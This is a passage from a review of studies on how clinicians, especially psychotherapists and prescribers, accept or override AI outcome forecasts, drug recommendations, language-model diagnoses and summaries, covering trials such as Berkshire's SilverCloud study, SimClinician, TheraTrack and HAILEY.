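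The tool gives no reason for a poor forecast and recommends no action. One practitioner objected, "But that doesn't tell me what I need to do". The participant numbering indicates that this was the person who had rejected the whole idea in the interviews. Thieme and colleagues deliberately left out recommendations so that the human, not the machine, would be accountable for interpreting a client's circumstances. That protects supporters' judgment, but it also makes them responsible for finding out what is wrong within a 15-minute review. SilverCloud Health promised more when it announced a trial of the tool. According to its *Mental Health and Machine Learning* (2022), a poor forecast would come with "bespoke insight" for redirecting the client to other modules.

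### How a forecast can bring about its own result

The model was trained on data from clients whose supporters had no predictions, so it predicts outcomes under usual care. Seeing a prediction may change the care a supporter gives. One practitioner imagined reading, after three sessions, that a client was unlikely to improve, thinking "What's the point?" and waiting for the supervision meeting. If the client then did not improve, the prediction would have helped to cause that outcome.

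If a supporter responds to a forecast of a poor outcome by working harder, the client could improve and the forecast would turn out to be wrong. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge the tool once it is in use, because a tool that discourages supporters could look more accurate than one that helps them.

The same uncertainty affects the decision to tolerate wrongly pessimistic forecasts. That decision makes sense if supporters work harder with those clients. If supporters give up on them, as the "double-edged sword" practitioner expected of colleagues, the setting exposes more clients to harm than a balanced one would. Interviews and mock-ups only show what people think they would do. Finding out what happens requires comparing clients whose supporters see forecasts with clients whose supporters don't.

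### Who had the last word

Thieme and colleagues do not say who would have decided if the practitioners had opposed the forecast. They mostly write "we chose". The research team selected the use of AI, its clinical collaborators judged the models "good enough" for real use, and SilverCloud's designers produced the final screen. Practitioners' objections led to the removal of several product features from the display. Only one practitioner clearly rejected the forecast itself, and this had no effect. Most of the others saw some value in it, so the case does not show whether a collective refusal would have stopped the project. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more favourable to AI than their colleagues.

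A later article by the company's researchers calls the tool "co-designed" with practitioners. That is a fair, if generous, description of the screen, since practitioners were reacting to other people's designs. They were only consulted on whether to forecast outcomes at all.

SilverCloud Health's *Exploring Machine Learning Tools to Improve Mental Health* describes a pilot in which six supporters in the United States used the tool for eight weeks. Researchers interviewed them every two weeks, and the company made further changes after the pilot. Clients who started with low scores were getting poor forecasts because their scores could not fall far enough to count as improvement, so the company stopped showing forecasts for them. It also changed "Likely to improve" to "Likely to achieve reliable improvement", added a reminder of the latest score and revised the training.

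### The trial in Berkshire

*Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 randomised trial in the Berkshire NHS service where the design sessions had taken place. The researchers invited all 74 practitioners who supported clients there, and 55 agreed to take part, so individuals could refuse the tool, at least for the length of the trial. The researchers did not seek explicit consent from clients, and they told practitioners not to share the forecasts with clients.

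Half of the practitioners received the tool, after training that included case scenarios and a discussion of the risks, and the rest worked as usual. The analysis covered 51 practitioners and the 1,034 clients who met the conditions for a forecast. The original target was 96 practitioners, according to the trial's register entry, *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy* (ISRCTN, 2021).

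The tool made no detectable difference to clients' symptoms overall. Depression and anxiety fell at about the same rate whether or not supporters had the tool, and similar proportions of clients showed reliable improvement. Clients whose supporters had the tool did slightly more on the platform, using an average of 7.9 exercises and aids compared with 7.4 and visiting 139 pages compared with 128, but they did not spend significantly more time there.

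The researchers then looked separately at clients whose first forecast was of a poor outcome for depression, anxiety or both. The tool was meant to help these clients, but they made up 63% of all clients, so the warnings are not much use to a supporter deciding whom to prioritise.

Clients with poor forecasts were an estimated 5% more likely to improve reliably on the depression measure if their supporter had the tool. Hisler and colleagues present this as a clinical benefit that needs replication. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory and neither the anxiety results nor the average depression scores showed the same pattern. The statistically significant result was a narrowing of the gap between clients with poor and good forecasts. By the article's coefficients, about half of the narrowing came from clients with poor forecasts doing better, and the other half from clients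 with good forecasts doing slightly worse, by an amount that chance could explain. Some practitioners had feared that clients with good forecasts would do worse, but a difference this uncertain can't confirm it.

The trial offers some reassurance that poor forecasts are not self-fulfilling. Clients with poor forecasts did no worse than similar clients in the other group, which suggests that supporters did not generally give up on them. In a survey, practitioners on average disagreed that a poor forecast meant they could do nothing, and were neutral on whether such forecasts were demotivating. They said they looked more closely at those clients and did not reduce their support for the others, although people may be reluctant to admit to cutting back. On average, they wanted to keep the tool. These findings may not hold for supporters who refuse to take part in a trial or who receive less training.

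Hisler and colleagues suggest that short written reviews may give supporters too little opportunity to act on a forecast. Differences between supporters accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clients' symptoms, which also leaves little room for a tool that works by changing what supporters do. A null result is not unusual in this field, and they cite a meta-analysis in which about 40% of the effects in trials of feedback to therapists were null or negative. The article does not report how often supporters disagreed with a forecast, or who turned out to be right, so it provides little evidence about the value of their overrides.

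SilverCloud sponsored and funded the trial, and all eight researchers worked for it or its American parent company, Amwell, during the project. It is unclear whether the forecasts went into routine use afterwards. Digital Marketplace's *SilverCloud by Amwell*, the product's entry in the British government's catalogue for public buyers, advertises progress tracking and automatic escalation of risk but does not list outcome prediction, though a short sales list could easily omit it.

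## Antidepressant recommendations and the rejection of wrong advice

The Berkshire trial did not establish whether supporters who disagreed with a forecast were right. Researchers can study that question in an experiment by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong and counting who follows it. Maia Jacobs, then in Harvard University's computer science department, led an early experiment of this kind in mental health care, on choosing an antidepressant, and a codesign project on the same decision. Both studies were published in 2021, before today's language models. All the participants prescribed drugs, so most were psychiatrists and primary care doctors, not therapists.

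A 2026 review, *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, describes choosing an antidepressant as mostly trial and error, with response rates of about 42% to 53%.

### The experiment with 220 clinicians

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 cases online, five of them without a recommendation. In the other 12, the screen showed a list of five drugs with a machine-learning model's supposed first choice at the top. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations themselves, making eight of the first choices right and four wrong. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants would not form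 a view of how accurate "the AI" was.

A choice counted as "right" if five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs agreed with it. They had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0), and a clinician's score on a case was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

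A recommendation could come with no explanation or with one of three kinds. The first was a placebo, a sentence saying only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. The second highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The third listed relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The average scores were:

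| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four aspects of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All cases with a recommendation | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation. Wrong recommendations lowered their scores by a small but statistically significant 0.16 standard deviations, and right ones raised them slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Across all 12 cases clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as without recommendations, whereas accepting the software's first choice every time would have scored 0.667. Since the right drug was worth a full point, clinicians can have chosen it in at most 38% of the cases where the software recommended it, so they also rejected a lot of good advice.

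On these averages, a wrong recommendation did about twice as much harm as a correct one did good. The software would have to be right about 68% of the time for the good to offset the harm, and in the experiment it was right 67% of the time.

None of the explanations detectably helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Scores were lowest when a wrong recommendation came with the four aspects of the patient's history, the only explanation with which scores fell significantly below those without a recommendation (by 0.28 standard deviations). However, the scores for wrong recommendations with this explanation (0.262) and with no explanation (0.298) did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. The comparison is imprecise because each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation.

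Clinicians also seem to have had little sense of when the advice had misled them. They were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent (between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale). However, they rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 compared with 3.52).

Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rejected advice more often and were more confident, but they were slightly less accurate. Those who called themselves "not familiar at all" chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Rejecting nearly every recommendation avoids the bad ones, but it also means rejecting the good ones, which were two-thirds of the total.

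The study's main weakness is its standard of correctness, which came from the ratings of five experts, all from the north-eastern United States. Practising psychiatrists scored an average of 0.357 against those ratings, and some of the gap may reflect reasonable disagreement. The treatment options also left out psychotherapy and combinations of drugs.

### What prescribers wanted from the software

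The codesign project began in March 2020, after Jacobs had collected the experimental data. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues showed prototypes to 14 primary care prescribers at an academic medical centre. Ten saw the first version and eight saw the second, and four of them saw both. Each session was a 30-minute video call.

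The researchers had already decided what the software would do. The first prototype gave a "stability score" (the chance that a patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months) and a "dropout score" (the chance that the patient would stop treatment early). Charts showed which model inputs had contributed most to each score. A separate part recommended drugs using rules written by two specialists.

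The prescribers did not find the charts very useful. One said the inputs "just feel a little random" and doubted that they would change what happened next. Participants also said they had no time during an appointment to judge whether to trust the software. They preferred to decide once, based on clinical trials and colleagues' experience. The researchers replaced the charts with a link to a page on how they had validated the model.

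Prescribers also objected to the stability score. Some could not say what they would do with it, and others worried that patients with a high score would get less attention. The description of the second prototype includes the dropout score but no longer mentions the stability score. The designers probably removed it because of these objections, although the paper does not say so outright.

The second version also let prescribers switch a patient's conditions on and off, adding poor concentration, for example, to see how the list of favourable drugs changed. As in the stroke software, clinicians could reject a model input for one patient without asking the developer. The switches changed the drug recommendations, which came from written rules, but the paper describes no such control over the statistical model that predicted dropout. Participants liked the switches and asked for more conditions,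 including pregnancy and suicidality.

The software sometimes surprised participants, for example by giving a high dropout risk to a patient whom one of them called "relatively bread and butter", or by listing drugs they would not normally prescribe. Most of them abandoned the recommendation when this happened. They were free to do so, but nobody had established whether the surprising output was right, so we can't tell whether they were rejecting errors or useful information. A model that never surprised anyone would have little to offer an experienced prescriber. Relying on surprise to catch errors would also miss wrong advice that looks ordinary.

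Prescribers did want an explanation when the output surprised them. They asked whether similar patients had dropped out because of side effects or because the drug did not work, which the charts could not have shown. Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations on demand that show how a recommendation departs from current guidelines. Leaving explanations off by default is reasonable for a 20-minute appointment, but it relies on clinicians noticing when to ask. In the earlier experiment, clinicians were as confident with wrong advice as with right advice, which suggests that they would often not have asked.

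### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can produce a recommendation and a persuasive argument for it in the same paragraph. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, says it is plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but that none of the studies it found tested this directly.

Since 2025, researchers have run randomised trials in which doctors receive deliberately wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received the model's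 original advice. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages appear to cover all six cases, so if the wrong advice affected only the three altered ones, scores on those fell by about twice as much. The training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. But the trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone, or whether the training helped.

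*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a way to help doctors notice errors. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

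This result supports using a warning more strongly than Jacobs's experiment supported any of its explanations, but the planted errors may make the method look better than it is. The researchers inserted wrong advice that the model had not originally given, so other models had a fair chance of detecting it. Models are more likely to share the errors they make on their own, and the light would stay green for those shared errors. The trial also combined the two cues, so either could account for the improvement.

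Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used errors GPT-4 made naturally. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases. Radiologists shown its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. They conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors.

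Their figures on following wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion well:

| Format of the output | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The first group's advantage came partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it only gave a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. More worryingly, radiologists who saw a ranked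 list of diagnoses accepted a wrong first choice much more often, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early.

Experience reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

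Clinicians' attitudes to AI may affect how they respond to wrong advice less than one would expect. In one of the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. By acting on the wrong label, they may have produced observations that seemed to confirm it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses, found a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the right ones.

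No trial appears to have given psychotherapists or psychologists deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The closest study is Jacobs's experiment with prescribers. One obstacle may be that fewer cases in psychotherapy have an agreed right answer. Researchers could write advice that misses a suicide risk, but it would be much harder to write advice that clearly makes the wrong choice between two accepted therapies.

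*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) raises a more basic objection to experiments of this kind. It criticises research on clinical decision support for assuming that a tool's output corresponds exactly to the decision being made and that the user either accepts or rejects it, and it lists Jacobs's experiment among the influential examples. A therapist might take a warning that a client is getting worse as a reason to ask about the past week, and never decide whether the warning was correct. An experiment that records only a final choice would miss that use. The criticism is fair, but it applies less when the software itself makes the clinician choose between "accept" and "override".

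### Signing for the software's advice

Designers can also try to influence how much clinicians rely on software by making one choice more of a commitment than the other. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a required signature. They described a fictitious hospital tool, AI Med Predict, that warned of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next 48 hours. The 292 participants, in Germany, each saw one of eight versions, in groups of 24 to 45. The versions differed in three respects:

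- The tool either listed the patient data behind the risk score or gave no explanation.
- It either recommended specific measures, such as changing a catheter, with a link to the treatment guideline, or made a general call for prevention.
- It either required a signature to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned measures, or required none.

Participants then rated on five-point scales their trust in the tool and how much it threatened their professional identity. One statement about threat was that the tool "reduces my control over clinical decisions".

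Explanations raised trust by about half a point, and specific advice raised it by about a quarter of a point. The signature had no detectable effect on trust, but it raised participants' sense of threat by about a third of a point (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). The average threat rating was only 1.9 out of 5, so most participants did not feel very threatened by any version.

Ackerhans and colleagues also report that explanations directly increased the sense of threat but indirectly reduced it by increasing trust. The evidence for the direct effect is thin, because it was significant in their main model but not in a simpler analysis, which also found no significant overall effect of explanations on threat.

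Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students, eight were doctors and six were nurses. They read a scenario and answered questions about it, and none of them received wrong advice or had a chance to reject any. The experiment therefore can't show whether signing makes clinicians check a prediction more carefully, which would be the best reason to require a signature. It does suggest that medical students see signing for a machine's advice as a loss of control. Ackerhans and colleagues recommend presenting AI output as advice that a person can overrule, and relieving individual practitioners of the duty to validate it.

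### One click to accept, an extra step to override

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) adds an extra step for clinicians who disagree with the AI, whereas the sepsis scenario added one for those who went along with it. SimClinician is a research platform for testing how psychologists might work with AI in diagnosing depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The screen shows evidence from a clinical interview, including a transcript, an analysis of the patient's voice and an animated face that reproduces the patient's expressions without revealing their identity. The AI rates depression from 0 to 4 and PTSD from 0 to 2. A psychologist can accept the ratings with one click, change them or defer the decision. Psychologists who raise or lower a rating are shown an "attestation", where they confirm or briefly justify the change.

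Their reason is the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option that takes no extra effort. A small obstacle to overriding should discourage impulsive changes while leaving psychologists free to make considered ones. They also cite electronic health records, where asking clinicians to justify exceptions has reduced inappropriate prescribing.

In their tests, the extra step raised acceptance of the AI's ratings by 22.9 percentage points. No psychologist took part. The researchers ran about 480,000 simulations based on 276 recorded interviews, with a program in place of the psychologist. For each case, the program assigns a probability to accepting, raising or lowering the ratings and picks one of these actions at random. If it picks an override whose probability is below a cut-off, it changes the override to an acceptance. The cut-off represents the effort of the extra step:

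if action = override and probability of that override < γ, then action = accept

A rule like this can only increase acceptance, by an amount that depends on the value chosen for γ. The 22.9 points therefore result largely from the program's assumptions and provide very little evidence about psychologists. The finding that the extra step hardly slows anyone down has the same weakness. In 95% of the simulated decisions, the response took less than about 139 milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to write a sentence.

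Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple, call for pilot studies with real ones, and suggest inviting clinicians to help design the obstacles to overriding. But they describe the increase in acceptance as an improvement in reliability, although they did not measure whether the accepted ratings were correct. An obstacle to overriding benefits patients only if the overrides it prevents would have done more harm than good. The precedent from prescribing may meet that condition because clinicians there are departing from an established standard, whereas a new model's rating of someone's depression is not such a standard.

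The model in Cenacchi and colleagues' study systematically underestimated the probability of PTSD because the interviews included very few people who had it. A psychologist who spots a missed case has to raise the rating, and the extra step reduced upward changes by two to three percentage points under two of the three simulated decision styles. The researchers count this reduction as avoiding unnecessary escalation of care, but because the model misses PTSD, some of the prevented changes could have been necessary corrections.

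The extra step also means that a psychologist who overrides the AI leaves a written statement that a manager or a lawyer can later examine, while one who accepts a wrong rating records only a click. Someone who is unsure, busy or worried about blame has good reason to accept. Developers can learn from the written reasons for overrides where the model goes wrong. But they could learn as much from the reasons for accepting, and asking for both would remove the incentive to agree.

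### Recording one's own judgment first

Another arrangement is to have clinicians enter their own assessment before they see the AI's. A psychologist would rate the patient's depression and PTSD and then see the model's ratings. If the two differed, the psychologist would briefly explain the final choice, whether or not it matched the model's. Accepting and overriding the model would then take the same effort, and clinicians would have to form their own view before accepting a rating.

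The evidence on this is mixed. The therapists in Lee and Chew's experiment recorded their own scores first, but wrong output from the software still led some of them to change right answers to wrong ones. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, directly compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis first with doctors who gave their own first. The seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's.

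Doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% overall, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored higher than either group, and the researchers had not planted any errors in its advice. The trial therefore shows that doctors may score lower if they commit to an answer before seeing good advice, but not how much doing so would protect them from bad advice. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with deliberately wrong advice from a language model.

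The trial revealed a practical problem with having the clinician answer first. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. A second opinion that depends on the first does little to catch mistakes, so the software should complete its analysis without access to the clinician's.

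Having clinicians record their own judgment first also shows what the AI changed. The doctors in that group had already committed to an answer, so Everett and colleagues could count how often they improved or got worse on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI. They improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. A clinic that records only whether staff accepted or overrode the output cannot count these changes, including how often its clinicians gave up a right answer.

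## Two language-model assistants tested by psychotherapists

Psychotherapists have tested two assistants that produce summaries or draft messages. Such text is harder to classify as right or wrong than most of the advice in the experiments on diagnosis and prescribing, because a therapist can keep some sentences and change or delete others. TheraTrack summarises what clients record between sessions. The other assistant helps therapists during live text chats with people seeking help to stop viewing child sexual abuse material. Therapists contributed to the design of both, and no real clients took part in either test.

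### What therapists wanted from TheraTrack

Psychotherapists often give clients homework, such as keeping a mood diary or writing down an upsetting thought and the evidence against it. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 licensed therapists who assign it. To keep track of homework, all 27 relied on what clients told them in sessions, 14 also used paper worksheets, and only five used any technology. The information ended up scattered across notes, email attachments and conversations. When a client had not done a task, therapists could not tell whether the client had forgotten it or avoided it out of anxiety.

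The survey also asked which functions therapists would like. Ten of the 27 wanted software that tracks changes in a client's condition, ten wanted access to clients' own insights, and ten wanted suggestions for the next assignment. Seven wanted automated summaries, which became a central part of the product.

Three therapists then met the researchers every week for an hour. They brought in examples of homework, showed how they review it and sketched screens. From the survey and these sessions, the researchers drew three requirements:

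- The software should bring all the material together in one place and let therapists choose what appears there.
- Therapists should be able to see a client's progress at a glance.
- The software should help therapists interpret what clients write, and let them check any interpretation against the original entries.

### From a client's entry to a summary, and back

TheraTrack collects homework, questionnaire scores and, if the client agrees, sleep and heart-rate data from a wearable device. When a therapist wants a summary, the software selects the relevant records and sends them to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with the therapist's preferences. It also instructs the model to invent nothing, write "No data" where records are missing, report conflicting entries without resolving them, and leave recommendations out of the summary. A therapist who wants suggestions has to ask a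 separate chat assistant, which puts a disclaimer before them.

The researchers tested the software with an invented client called Elias, a first-year doctoral student. After a rejection, Elias recorded the thought "My papers will never be accepted." After reading a difficult manuscript, he wrote that he was "not able to re-implement their idea". If the summary stated that Elias repeatedly expects to fail at research, the therapist could open these two entries, because each statement links to the records behind it. The entries also contain Elias's answers to his own thoughts, for example that he is only in his first year and has plenty of time.

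One therapist might accept the statement and raise it in the next session, while another might reject it as too strong because Elias is already arguing against these thoughts. Wang and colleagues say that therapists can revise or disregard the model's interpretation, but they do not describe a way to correct the summary. A rejected statement could therefore reappear in the next summary.

A source link shows which entry supports a statement, but not why the model chose that entry over the others. The charts in the stroke software, by contrast, showed which model inputs had most influenced a score.

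Therapists have more control over what TheraTrack displays. They choose which panels and sources to include, which topics come first, and whether the summary is a paragraph or a detailed report. They can also switch it off. Each therapist can therefore reject a feature without asking the developer or persuading colleagues, which SilverCloud's supporters could not do with their forecast. But therapists can choose only from the options the developers provide. One who practises Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, could not enter it as an approach, and another found that the tool lacked the questionnaires they use for trauma and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

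### The pilot with 14 therapists

Fourteen therapists with 1 to 26 years of experience each tried TheraTrack in a single session between March and May 2025. They spent 15 to 20 minutes exploring Elias's records and then gave an interview. Eleven strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload, and half were clearly willing to use the software in the long term.

According to the abstract, the pilot showed that TheraTrack reduced therapists' cognitive load, the mental effort of reviewing the material. The evidence is weak, because the researchers did not measure effort or have therapists review the same records without the software. The finding rests on therapists' impressions after a brief trial. Some therapists also described extra work, because they stopped to compare the summary with their own reading when it stressed a theme they had not noticed. This check takes time, but it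 is a therapist's only protection against a misleading summary.

The nine of 14 therapists with more than three years in practice mainly valued the summaries for getting them to the important information faster. Less experienced therapists used the summaries to check their own interpretations and gain confidence. Participants worried that beginners might defer to a tidy summary, and one had recently seen a master's student treat everything in the textbook as true.

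Wang and colleagues also report that dependence on the software varied with how long therapists had used it, but this can only be a prediction because nobody had used it for more than about 20 minutes. One therapist in her first year of practice expected to need the full summary at first and to prefer a list of highlights later. The pilot included no deliberately wrong summaries, so it did not test whether beginners would be more likely to believe one.

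### Can a source link reveal what a summary leaves out?

In another of Elias's entries, his girlfriend did not answer a call and he thought she was ignoring him on purpose. In a further entry, his best friend did not reply to a message and he concluded that they were no longer best friends. If the summary mentions only his research, a therapist could check every link, find that each leads to a genuine entry supporting the summary, and still not learn that Elias also expects people to abandon him. To find that out, the therapist would have to read the entries that the summary does not cite, which is work the summary is supposed to save them.

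Links can also make therapists trust a summary without opening any of the entries. One participant trusted TheraTrack because it backed up its summaries with raw data, and several found it hard to imagine the software making things up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a summary with links can still omit relevant context, and that Elias's records were unusually complete, so participants may not have met the gaps and contradictions of real cases. They suggest showing how much evidence supports each general statement. For example, the article prints seven of Elias's thought records, and a therapist who saw "based on two of seven" beside a statement would at least know there were five more to read.

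Counsellors in Germany did notice omissions when they tested a similar tool. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) evaluated an assistant for email counselling that they had designed with counsellors. Over four weeks, 34 counsellors corresponded with trained students who played clients. The assistant produced summaries, a map of the client's relationships, hypotheses about the case and suggestions for the next step. In several functions, counsellors could hover over a symbol to see the source passage or click to jump to it. They still complained of information "with no basis in the message content" and of summaries "overlooking crucial information".

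The links probably helped counsellors catch invented statements more than omissions. A counsellor who looks for the passage behind an invented statement will find none. Counsellors most likely noticed the omissions because they had read the emails, which the software displayed beside the summary. The 36 conversations averaged five client messages each, few enough to read in full. A therapist could not so easily check a summary against months of diary entries.

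Counsellors could edit the assistant's text and add whatever was missing. Steigerwald and colleagues report how often counsellors opened each function but not how often they corrected the text, and opening a function is a poor measure of acceptance. Counsellors opened the hypotheses 178 times, second only to the suggestions for the next step, yet seven of their ten comments on the hypotheses were negative. Some found them superficial but useful to think about. Counsellors liked the relationship map least. It assigned people the wrong roles and listed institutions twice, and 14 of the 15 comments on it were negative.

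### The assistant for live chat

The second assistant was developed for a European project that offers anonymous therapy by text chat to people who view child sexual abuse material. Clients have one 50-minute session a week for four weeks. Deshpande, Fishere and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an AI-Assistant to Therapists in a Chat-based Psychological Intervention*, began by interviewing one of the therapists, who found it hard to remember clients' details, judge their mood and paraphrase with empathy.

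Six therapists then discussed possible functions in a focus group. They wanted therapists to stay in control and the assistant to work with them, "not the reverse". The researchers built suggested replies, summaries and a search function from these ideas, but left out others, such as tracking the client's mood during a session. The assistant stays hidden until the therapist presses a button marked "Ask AI".

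A language model does not write the suggested replies. The researchers had too little data to train one for this purpose, and the content filters on commercial models block the subject. The software instead picks from messages that therapists wrote in earlier training sessions, in which one therapist played the client. It turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

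similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here, a is the client's latest message and b is one of the therapists' earlier messages. The therapist sees the three messages with the highest scores.

Suppose a client writes, "I nearly went back to it last night," and one of the suggestions is "What was happening last night before you felt the urge?" If the therapist clicks on it, the text moves into the message box, but nothing reaches the client until the therapist presses send. The therapist might first replace "felt the urge" with the client's own words, or delete the suggestion and ask something else.

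As described, the score measures how closely a therapist's earlier message resembles what the client has just written, not how well that message would answer the client. A message that merely repeats the client's topic could therefore score higher than a good question. Therapists saw the scores, but these did not influence their choices.

The six therapists tested the assistant in 20-minute simulated chats, again with someone playing the client, and then tried the search and the summaries separately. Their reactions differed by function:

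| Function | What therapists could do with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested replies | Send, edit or ignore them | Two therapists used them often; the others read them but did not use them |
| Summary of the chat | Edit it and copy it into their notes | The most popular function, though therapists had little confidence in its accuracy (0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3) |
| Search of earlier messages | Jump to any of the ten closest matches | Worked for single words but less well for phrases; some therapists saw little need for it during a session |

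The suggestions sometimes missed the context of the conversation or did not fit the therapist's style. The two therapists who often used them liked having help varying their wording. Therapists could reject suggestions immediately and without giving a reason, whereas SimClinician's design requires psychologists to confirm or justify a changed rating. Rejecting suggestions still took some attention, since therapists read them while a client was waiting, but they did not find this very disruptive.

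Two therapists also rated 16 summaries for language and content, and their ratings agreed less than chance would predict. Two raters are too few for a firm conclusion. But if therapists disagree about whether a summary covers the important points, no single summary will seem complete to all of them, which is a practical reason to let them edit it. The summaries came from BART and FLAN-T5, small language models far weaker than today's. A current model would write better summaries, but therapists could still disagree about what belongs in them.

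### HAILEY, an earlier trial with peer supporters

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the best-known trial of suggested replies, tested a system called HAILEY with 300 peer supporters rather than therapists. They used TalkLife, an online platform where people support one another, typically without training in counselling. The researchers recruited them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a journal published the results in 2023.

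HAILEY suggests changes to a reply that the supporter has begun. If the supporter answers a post about stress at work with "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question about the person's boss. The supporter can accept each change with a click, rewrite it or ignore it.

Each participant replied to ten existing posts in a copy of the chat interface, outside the platform. The researchers had removed posts about suicide and self-harm. Both groups received brief training in empathy, and 139 of the 300 participants also had access to HAILEY. Replies from the group with HAILEY averaged 1.77 out of 6 on an automatic measure of empathy, compared with 1.48 for the other group. This difference of 0.29 points is the 19.6% increase that later articles often cite. In a separate comparison, other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with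 HAILEY 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time. Participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies gained the most, averaging 1.74 with HAILEY compared with 1.25 without it.

Participants had no trouble ignoring HAILEY. About 22% of those whose behaviour the researchers could classify never asked for suggestions, and fewer than 3% always asked for them and always used them. Some objected that the suggestions were worded as if the participant had been through the same problem as the person they were answering. Participants flagged 2.9% of HAILEY's responses as inappropriate or unsafe, mostly because they were irrelevant.

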